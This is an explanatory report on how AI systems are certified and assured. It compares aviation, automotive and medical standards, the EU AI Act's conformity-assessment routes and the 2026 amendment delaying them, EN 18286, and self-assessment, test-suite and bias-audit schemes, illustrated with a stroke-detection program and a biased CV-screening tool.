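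Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, also loses most of its value for AI systems. It is one of the main checks on conventional software, where it is useful because untested code might hide an error. DO-178C requires tests to cover every statement at level C and both outcomes of every decision at level B. At level A, tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

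A neural network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, and adds the results. Many units then replace a negative total with zero. If such a unit computes 2*x* − *y*, it returns 2 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. When *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the total is −1, so it returns zero. Those two tests cover both outcomes of the only decision in the code, which is whether the total is negative.

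Now suppose training went wrong and the first weight is 0.1 when it should be 2. The same tests return 0.1 and zero, but they run the same code, so coverage is still 100% even though one unit responds twenty times too weakly. Real networks repeat a few such operations millions of times, so a single brain scan can run nearly every line of the program. High coverage therefore gives an assessor almost no evidence of whether the program can recognise a stroke.

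Machine-learning development also fits poorly with aviation standards, which require a project to move through planned phases and produce documents at each one. Engineers instead train a model, look at its mistakes, change the data and train it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes this mismatch as a recurring obstacle. It also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and restrictions on the system's design each cover only some of what a certifier needs to know.

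The old standards are still worth keeping, although they lack a way to judge the learned part of the software. The stroke software contains plenty of ordinary code, such as the code that loads scans and sends alerts, and IEC 62304 suits that code well. Change control and fault reports matter at least as much for a trained model as for any other software. A model that stops learning before release stays the same until somebody replaces it, so an assessor can test a fixed version.

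### Two meanings of risk in one factory

One solution might be to keep the industry's standard and add an AI standard to it. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) examined what would happen if makers of class III medical devices, the highest risk class, which includes pacemakers and heart valves, tried this. The AI checks pictures of each device for defects in the factory and is not part of the device itself. The paper draws on published work and expert consultation, not a trial, so the difficulties it describes are forecasts.

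The two sets of standards use the word "risk" differently because they have different origins. ISO 14971 comes from ISO Guide 51, which is about product safety and treats risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risk, comes from ISO Guide 73, which treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

Suppose the inspection system wrongly rejects one good heart valve in twenty. Under ISO 14971, this is barely a risk, because a scrapped valve can't hurt a patient. Under ISO/IEC 23894, it could be a serious one, because it could raise the company's costs and delay deliveries. If the system lets through a cracked valve, that is a risk under both standards, but general risk management also allows a company to share the risk, for example by insuring against it. Insurance would not count as a control under ISO 14971, because it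 covers some of the company's losses without making the patient any safer.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues don't consider the frameworks incompatible. ISO/IEC 23894 also covers effects on people and society, and a careful company could map one set of terms onto the other. They still expect that ISO 14971, ISO 13485 or both will need revision. Until then, a factory could have two risk files that rate the same fault differently, and an auditor would have to work out which one governs the decision to ship.

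The standards also differ on what happens after approval. Under the existing medical rules, a factory regularly recalibrates its measuring tools but can usually leave a validated pass-or-fail inspection alone until a fault turns up. The AI standards call for regular reviews and checks for changes in the incoming data, even if the model never changes. The AI standards' approach is better, because a new lamp or slightly shinier metal can change every image the system receives, and the system will keep passing and failing parts without flagging the change.

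Record-keeping could be expensive. Manufacturers often keep validation records for as long as patients might live, which can mean more than 70 years. The medical rules don't require them to keep raw training images, but emerging AI standards imply that they should. A company with thousands of inspection points and high-resolution cameras might decide against AI inspection because of the storage cost. Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggest keeping every image of a defect and only a random sample of the rest.

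The paper is more sceptical about explainability tools, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, because different tools suit different models and there is no agreed way to validate their results. It prefers evidence about the whole process, including where the images came from, how much the people labelling them disagreed, and which version of the model made each decision. It also proposes running a new system in the factory for two or three months with its verdicts hidden while human inspectors work as usual. The company then compares the two sets of results before formal validation. The stroke software's maker could do the same in a hospital without exposing any patient to the program's mistakes.

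### New guidance for vehicles and machines

The car industry has published the most specific guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related AI in ordinary road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it addresses, among other things, "output insufficiencies" that make a vehicle behave dangerously. For example, a camera system might fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, even though no part has broken and the code runs as written. ISO 26262 concentrates on malfunctions, so it can miss this kind of failure.

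ISO/PAS 8800 has 172 pages, but it covers the general principles of machine learning and, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of methods such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publication. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers testing and related methods for AI in vehicles, but it is an information report with no mandatory requirements.

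UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 and released a third edition in 2023. The developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An independent assessor reviews it. UL 4600 sets no required number of test miles or maximum crash rate, but it has long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, which makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward subject. A safety case suits machine learning better than a fixed list of coding tasks because the developer can choose evidence that fits the system. It also relies heavily on the assessor to recognise a bad argument.

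For other industries, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet. For a factory robot, they might look like this:

- AI performs the safety function, for example by spotting a person in the robot's path.
- AI steers the robot, and a conventional light barrier stops it when somebody comes too close.
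- Engineers use AI to help design the light barrier's controller.

The light barrier is the easiest of these to certify, because engineers can apply IEC 61508 to it and worry less about what the AI might do. But this approach works only if a simple device can detect the danger and the system has a safe state to switch to. It suits a robot arm, which can stop, but not a program that looks for strokes, because no simple device can detect a stroke the program has missed.

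A technical report gives information but contains no requirements to certify against. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, should go further. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a comprehensive guide for people who develop safety-related systems with AI, and says it has the same scope as the report. The series is still in progress, and comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

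### Aviation stops short of the dangerous functions

Aviation regulators and manufacturers have worked on the problem together since 2019, through a joint effort by SAE International's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114. Their *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published in 2021, explained why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. The group then began writing a new standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to cover the learned component, while DO-178C and related standards continue to cover the rest of the aircraft's systems.

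The draft describes development as a W-shaped process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, explains that the first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the onboard computer. Separating the two is useful because a model that performs well in the laboratory can change slightly when engineers compress it to fit a smaller chip.

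Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The group then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Worked examples and other supporting material should follow by mid-2027.

EASA has developed the idea of learning assurance, which its 2024 concept paper defines as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must also meet its requirements, handle data it was not trained on and remain reliable when conditions vary. The developer therefore has to justify the data and the training in roughly the way it once had to justify the code.

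In June 2026, EASA proposed a new edition of the concept paper, extending it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Comments closed in August. The agency is also turning its ideas into regulation. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each area of aviation.

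Both efforts have so far excluded the most dangerous functions. EASA said in its 2024 paper that it would initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B, because there is little operating experience and no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D. The SAE and EUROCAE draft of August 2025 likewise stopped at level C, where the worst expected result of a failure is a minor injury. It covered only models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service.

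This caution can exclude systems that would improve safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, identify perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A system that helped pilots see a runway through fog might prevent more accidents than it caused, but a limit based only on the consequences of failure does not count the accidents prevented. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not, and intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. But if the limit keeps machine learning out of critical functions, that experience will have to come from less critical ones, where the failures may be different.

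Medical regulators already allow AI that checks scans for strokes, although a missed stroke can kill. Part of the reason may be that a doctor normally reads the scan too, whereas a pilot in fog may have only seconds to notice that the software is wrong.

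## How does EU law match the assessment to the risk?

Aviation's software standard requires more work, and more independent checks, as the possible harm grows. The EU AI Act uses a coarser scale. Every listed high-risk system has to meet the same requirements, whether it ranks job applicants or looks for strokes. The main difference is who checks the system, and for most of the list it is the maker.

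These requirements don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment keeps the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach, so companies can already tell which route they will have to follow.

### How a system gets onto the list

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The stroke software qualifies as a medical device.

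The amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component". In a lift, AI that only predicts demand to save energy doesn't count as one, but AI that stops the doors from closing on someone does. In the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a component also counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever its maker intended it for.

The second route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The CV tool is covered because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. The list is based on a system's purpose, not on how many people it affects, so it covers a tool that sorts ten applications a year for a bakery as well as one that sorts ten million.

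A maker can exempt its own system from the Annex III list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as the CV tool. The text summariser is a less clear case when officials use it on asylum files. Annex III includes systems that help authorities examine asylum claims, but the maker could argue that summarising is only preparatory. That argument looks weak if the summary leaves out the reason the applicant fled and the official never opens the full file.

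The maker takes this decision alone. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and enter the system in an EU database. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt reported that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, thought such decisions should not stay purely inside the company. The Commission had proposed dropping the database entry, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form.

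### From the requirements to the CE mark

Articles 8 to 15 cover the system itself. Article 8 is a general duty to comply with the rest, which would require the CV tool's maker to:

- run a risk-management process throughout the tool's life (Article 9)
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10)
- write technical documentation and make the tool keep logs (Articles 11 and 12)
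- give employers clear instructions, and make sure a person can oversee the tool and overrule it (Articles 13 and 14)
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The Act doesn't set an error rate that counts as "appropriate", for CV tools or anything else. The maker must test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. This gives an employer an accuracy figure, which an ISO 9001 certificate wouldn't provide, but the maker has a lot of control over what the figure measures.

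The Act is stricter on bias than ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001, because Article 10 requires the maker to look specifically for discrimination. The amended Act also lets the maker use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, if no other data would reveal the bias. The maker must protect those data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. But the maker of the biased CV tool could look for discrimination with the same flawed test and find none.

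Article 17 also requires a quality-management system with thirteen elements, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and a clear allocation of responsibility. The system must be proportionate to the size of the company. With 100 employees, the CV tool's maker would probably count as a small or medium-sized enterprise, so it could also use a simplified form for its technical documentation. The amendment does not lower the level of protection that smaller companies must provide.

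The Act also extends further up the supply chain than an ISO 9001 audit. If the CV tool runs on another company's frontier model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the tool's maker will get. The amendment adds fines for breaking this rule.

After the conformity assessment, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toasters and toys. For most Annex III systems, the maker must also register the system in the EU database before the first sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

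### Who checks which system

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For the examples so far, it works like this:

| System | Why it is on the list | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Office text summariser | It isn't | Nobody has to |
| CV-screening tool | Annex III, employment | The maker |
| Art installation that reads viewers' emotions | Annex III, biometrics | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
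| Stroke software | Medical device | A notified body, under medical-device law |

A frontier model is not on the list in its own right, and its maker has separate duties.

The CV tool's maker follows Annex VI, the procedure for internal control. It checks that its quality-management system meets Article 17, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. It also confirms that the tool's design process and planned monitoring match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to approve the result, although an authority can ask for the documents later.

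Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need assessment by a notified body. The category covers systems that identify people remotely, such as by finding a face in a crowd, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or recognise emotions. The maker can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can write when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the maker has applied them only in part, it must have the system assessed by a notified body under Annex VII.

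Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the maker's quality-management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. It gets access to the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the maker's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. It also carries out periodic audits. The
process combines a certificate for the maker with something close to a certificate for the AI system. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

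The result can be odd. Harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 don't exist yet, so if the duties applied today, a notified body would have to assess the film whose plot changes with the viewer's expression but not the software that decides which applicants a recruiter sees.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure. The stroke software's maker would go to a notified body under medical-device law, and that body would check the AI Act's requirements and the Article 17 system as part of the same assessment. The product's procedure takes precedence even if the product also falls under Annex III.

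Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. A toymaker, for instance, can often assess its own toys this way. If a toy contains a high-risk AI system, the toymaker keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment's preamble states that including a high-risk AI system in a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body.

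Cars and aircraft stay under their own laws, and the EU is gradually adding equivalent AI requirements to those laws. The amendment moves machinery into this group, including factory robots that use AI to steer around people. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why most makers assess themselves

The original Act's preamble lets makers assess most systems outside product law themselves, "at least in an initial phase", because existing certifiers mostly come from product safety and the risks are different. A laboratory that can test a pacemaker may not know how to assess an exam-marking program. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

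A simple check before sale and a serious investigation afterwards might also suit the type of harm the CV tool causes, because people can usually find and correct its errors. Sending every such tool to a few inexperienced notified bodies could produce a long queue and some superficial certificates.

But this argument doesn't fit all of Annex III, which also includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and systems that help decide asylum claims. A power failure can kill, and a wrongly refused asylum seeker may be sent back to danger. Makers assess these systems under Annex VI too, even though the harm can be irreversible. The Act decides who should check a system mainly by the type of law and technology, and only loosely by how bad a failure would be.

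Under self-assessment, the company judging the system loses money if the system fails the assessment. Even an honest company can repeat its own mistakes. With the biased CV tool, the engineers who thought equal shortlisting rates proved fairness would write the documentation, and their colleagues would probably read it with the same assumption. A notified body might also miss the fault, but at least its reviewers would not have chosen the test.

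The Act relies on penalties to deter makers from breaking its rules. A company that breaches its duties as the maker of a listed system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so if the CV tool's maker has a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is €300,000. The penalty is an effective deterrent only if an authority examines the tool, and rejected applicants may not know enough to alert one.

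### What a harmonised standard changes

EU product laws since 1985 have generally contained only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission described the process in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that rely on the standard are then presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

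Following the standard is voluntary, and the presumption of conformity doesn't require a certificate. The CV tool's maker could apply a harmonised standard itself and mention it in the declaration. An authority would then have to presume that the tool complies with the law, but could still show that it doesn't. Harmonised standards matter more for a biometric system, because they also let the maker avoid a notified body.

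Much therefore depends on the people who write the standards. What counts as sufficiently representative data, or as a serious enough risk to an applicant's rights, is partly a political question, and most people know little about standards committees. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

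### EN 18286 beside the two ISO standards

EN 18286 is the first of these standards to be ready, but it covers only the quality-management system in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement from the two European standards bodies that produced the standard, therefore overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes it as suitable for any sector and aimed mainly at organisations that supply high-risk AI systems.

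EN 18286 differs most from ISO 9001 in what "quality" means. ISO 9001 requires legal compliance but also gives a central place to customers and the company's own objectives. In EN 18286, quality means compliance with the AI Act. The draft's contents list (DIN, 2025) reflects this, since the company identifies its regulatory requirements before it determines the scope of its quality system. Pleasing employers or meeting its maker's sales and accuracy targets would not count as quality for the CV tool in this sense.

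The standard turns the thirteen elements of Article 17 into working procedures. They fall roughly into these groups:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the company will manage changes to the system
- procedures for design, development, quality control and testing, and the technical specifications the company will use
- data management and the risk-management process from Article 9
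- monitoring after release, reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities
- record-keeping, resources and a description of who is responsible for what

A company with an ISO certificate doesn't have to start again. EN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The CV tool's maker could keep its existing procedures for document control, internal audits and corrective action, and add what is missing, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

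The Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, found ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for Article 17. The standard serves the organisation's own objectives, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each listed system complies with the law and so protects health, safety and fundamental rights, even when this conflicts with those objectives.

| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
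| Object | How an organisation manages quality | How an organisation manages AI | How a maker of AI systems manages compliance with the Act |
| Aim | Products that consistently meet customer and legal requirements | Responsible AI work, in line with the organisation's own objectives | Systems that meet the Act's requirements |
| Freedom to leave things out | Requirements that don't apply, with a reason, if products still conform | Any Annex A control that the risk assessment shows to be unnecessary | None for the elements of Article 17, though smaller companies can handle them more simply |
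| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of compliance | No presumption of compliance | Presumption of compliance for the quality-management system |

It is slightly unclear whether the presumption for EN 18286 covers Article 17. The European Commission's request for the standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system. However, the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both those requirements and the Article 17 duties, and CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a clearer way to demonstrate compliance with Article 17. Most companies will probably treat the question as settled.

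Like the ISO standards, EN 18286 sets requirements for the maker but no error limits for the CV tool itself.

### Where the standards and notified bodies stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard and describes the rest as still under development.

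CEN-CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that followed it in August was therefore using a finished European standard that did not yet create a presumption of conformity.

The most important missing standard is probably prEN 18228, on risk management, which was still a draft in October. It should give makers a way to meet Article 9. ISO's existing guidance on AI risk can't simply take its place, because that guidance focuses on risks to the organisation's objectives, while Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CV tool rejects qualified women, its maker has to count this as a risk even if no customer complains and no sale is lost.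 Without prEN 18228, the maker has a harmonised way to organise its work but no harmonised method for deciding which of the remaining risks are acceptable.

Standards for the other requirements, including logging and cybersecurity, are also unfinished. The amendment now requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this should let companies follow one set of standards for both. That could help the medical-device factory with two risk files, but it also means more work for committees that are already late.

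It is unclear how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the Act. Certifiers need a national authority's approval to become notified bodies, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most member states behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that approve notified bodies for AI medical devices.

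The amendment temporarily allows notified bodies that already work under a product law, such as the one for medical devices, to assess high-risk AI in those products too, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this as an 18-month power, which would end about six months before the duties for products begin. Unless the authorities process applications quickly, the bodies could lose this power just before manufacturers need them most.

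Certifiers get a simpler application process. They can submit one application covering both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this, and one designation under the AI Act can cover several product laws. A new list of codes specifies which kinds of AI each certifier may assess, with separate codes for image systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. In principle, this should stop a certifier that only understands image recognition from assessing a chatbot.

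### The delay and the objections to it

The amendment, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Annex III systems, including the CV tool, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. High-risk AI in regulated products, including the stroke software, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

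The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Niestadt reports a Commission estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that its changes were technical. That reason is hard to accept when the delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

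The Commission had first proposed to tie the dates to the standards. The duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that suitable standards or other tools were available, and the duties for products twelve months after, but neither would have begun later than the present dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, also wanted the dates to depend on the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates, which Parliament and the Council chose.

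Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready. In that case, the CV tool's maker would have to work out from the Act itself what counts as representative data or acceptable risk. Without standards, a maker of emotion-recognition software would also have to find a notified body.

Consumer and civil-rights groups objected to the delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also argued that the Commission's proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". But Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extra time reasonable.

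The reasons for waiting are stronger for the stroke software than for the CV tool. The stroke software needs a notified body, and its maker can do little if nobody is qualified to assess it. The CV tool's maker assesses its own work, so a shortage of notified bodies doesn't delay it. It does lack standards, and a small company would find it expensive to interpret Article 10 without them. But it could already test whether its tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men without a harmonised standard.

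Niestadt cites a warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that changes made in the meantime to product laws, such as the one on medical devices, could make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable. The amendment itself lets the Commission exempt a product from particular AI Act duties if the product law gives equivalent protection. It forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so the effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

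The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the requirements. The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If the CV tool's maker first sells version 4.2 in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new employers for years without the assessment. Frequent updates would eventually bring most software under the rules, but the exemption gives a company a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even when a better one is available. If the maker intends the tool for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

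## What assurance suits a medium-risk AI system?

The EU's rules won't apply to the CV tool until December 2027, and even then its maker will assess its own work. An employer who wants better evidence can ask for anything from a questionnaire that the maker fills in to a certification mark from an outside body. How much to ask for depends partly on what "medium risk" means, which varies between schemes.

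### Grading the middle of the scale

The EU AI Act grades systems mainly by their purpose and has no medium class. Canada's federal government looks at how a decision affects people and how long the effects last. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support the government's administrative decisions. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

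| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as level III |
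| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

These were the duties before the government amended the directive in June 2025. The amendments strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior managers, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

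Level II is the closest match to a medium-risk system. The CV tool could arguably belong at level II or III, because an employer can easily reconsider a rejected applicant before the job is filled, but not afterwards. Of the two, only level III requires a human to make the final decision.

Peer review starts at level II, but the department chooses the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. They can be academics, experts from elsewhere in government or a paid contractor. The reviewers have no pass mark to apply. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, someone who worked on the directive recalled that people had wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

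The department's own answers also determine whether any outsider reviews the system. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that helps manage the workload of benefit claims was rated level I, so it needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. That may well be right for software that mainly affects which files staff handle first. But if a department scores a system too low, the low score also removes the requirement for a peer review that might have caught the error.

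Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, the questionnaire used to assess the art installation, has assessors rate risk separately for fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection, as Autischer and colleagues describe it. It gives no overall level. The CV tool might be high-risk for fairness and low-risk for safety, and a single score could hide that difference. Separate ratings are more informative for engineers but less convenient for a legislature that has to decide which systems need an outside check. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* address that decision by listing systems that always need an impact assessment and systems that never do, with a screening step for the rest.

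### Self-assessment with a questionnaire

In a documented self-assessment, the maker answers set questions about its system and keeps the evidence for its answers. This costs little beyond staff time. Autischer and colleagues' work on an art installation shows how much a conscientious team can achieve this way.

The exercise covered only reliability and fairness, leaving out other medium-risk dimensions for lack of time. The original software sorted faces into four emotions with about 54% accuracy, which seemed passable. Further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, compared with the 25% that guessing among four options would give.

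The team added images, used another program to label each face by race, gender and age, and trained a much larger model. Then they went through the questionnaire again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for men and women | Not measured | 66% and 70% |
| Accuracy by race | Not measured | From 62% to nearly 70% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |

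The new model passed on both dimensions, with a minimum accuracy of 60%. This is an improvement, although the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. Autischer and colleagues treat higher confidence as a sign of reliability, but a model should be about as confident as it is accurate. If the 79% confidence figure is an average over all its answers, the new model is overconfident.

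The result for older people shows the main weakness of self-assessment. The team couldn't find more training images for this group, reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience, and passed the system on fairness anyway. An outside assessor might have accepted this reasoning, but the team would have had to persuade them.

Autischer and colleagues don't report hours or costs. The work was clearly substantial, because they had to rebuild an abandoned program before they could fix anything, and they still covered only two of the six dimensions. A company assessing a product it already maintains would have an easier start.

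Completing the catalogue would not make the installation legal to sell under the AI Act once the Act's duties apply. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and it doesn't replace the Act's assessment procedure or the maker's duties. Autischer and colleagues therefore recommend it as preparation.

Self-assessment also depends on people doing it. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York State auditors examined how New York City's government manages its own AI. They were concerned that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used.

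### Impact assessments and test suites

An impact assessment starts with the people a system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, offers guidance on when to carry one out and what to record, including the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the groups affected and the likely benefits and harms. A company can use it to carry out the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC 42005 sets no requirements itself, so a company can't be certified against it.

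For the CV tool, the team might realise that people returning from a career break could rank too low because the tool treats employment gaps as a warning sign. Engineers who only looked at overall accuracy might never examine that group. But the assessment is still the maker's own prediction. It doesn't measure how much the tool lowers those applicants' rankings, and the maker may not know how each employer uses the rankings.

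A standard test suite can supply some of those measurements. One example is AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022 and later released as open-source software. A company runs it on its own model to measure fairness, robustness to altered inputs and how much each input influences the output. The company also completes a checklist about its procedures. The fairness tests can compare how often a model wrongly rejects people from different groups, a comparison that the maker of the biased CV tool left out. To make that comparison, the maker would need data on which applicants were qualified, and someone would have to judge that.

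AI Verify does not set a minimum ethical standard, and companies choose their own test data. The maker of a CV-screening tool could test it on applications for office jobs, get good results, and then sell it to hospitals for hiring nurses. Employers can use AI Verify results to compare two products only if both makers tested on similar data. The original software was built for models that classify or predict from tables and images, and Singapore has since added a separate toolkit for language models.

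### New York's bias audits

An outside audit takes some of these choices away from the maker. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

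The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The result is called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might well be breaking others.

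The biased CV tool would get a perfect result in the city's audit because it shortlists men and women at the same rate, which makes both ratios 1.00. The independent auditor would miss the gap between qualified men and qualified women, just as the maker did, because the city requires the same comparison of all applicants that the maker had chosen.

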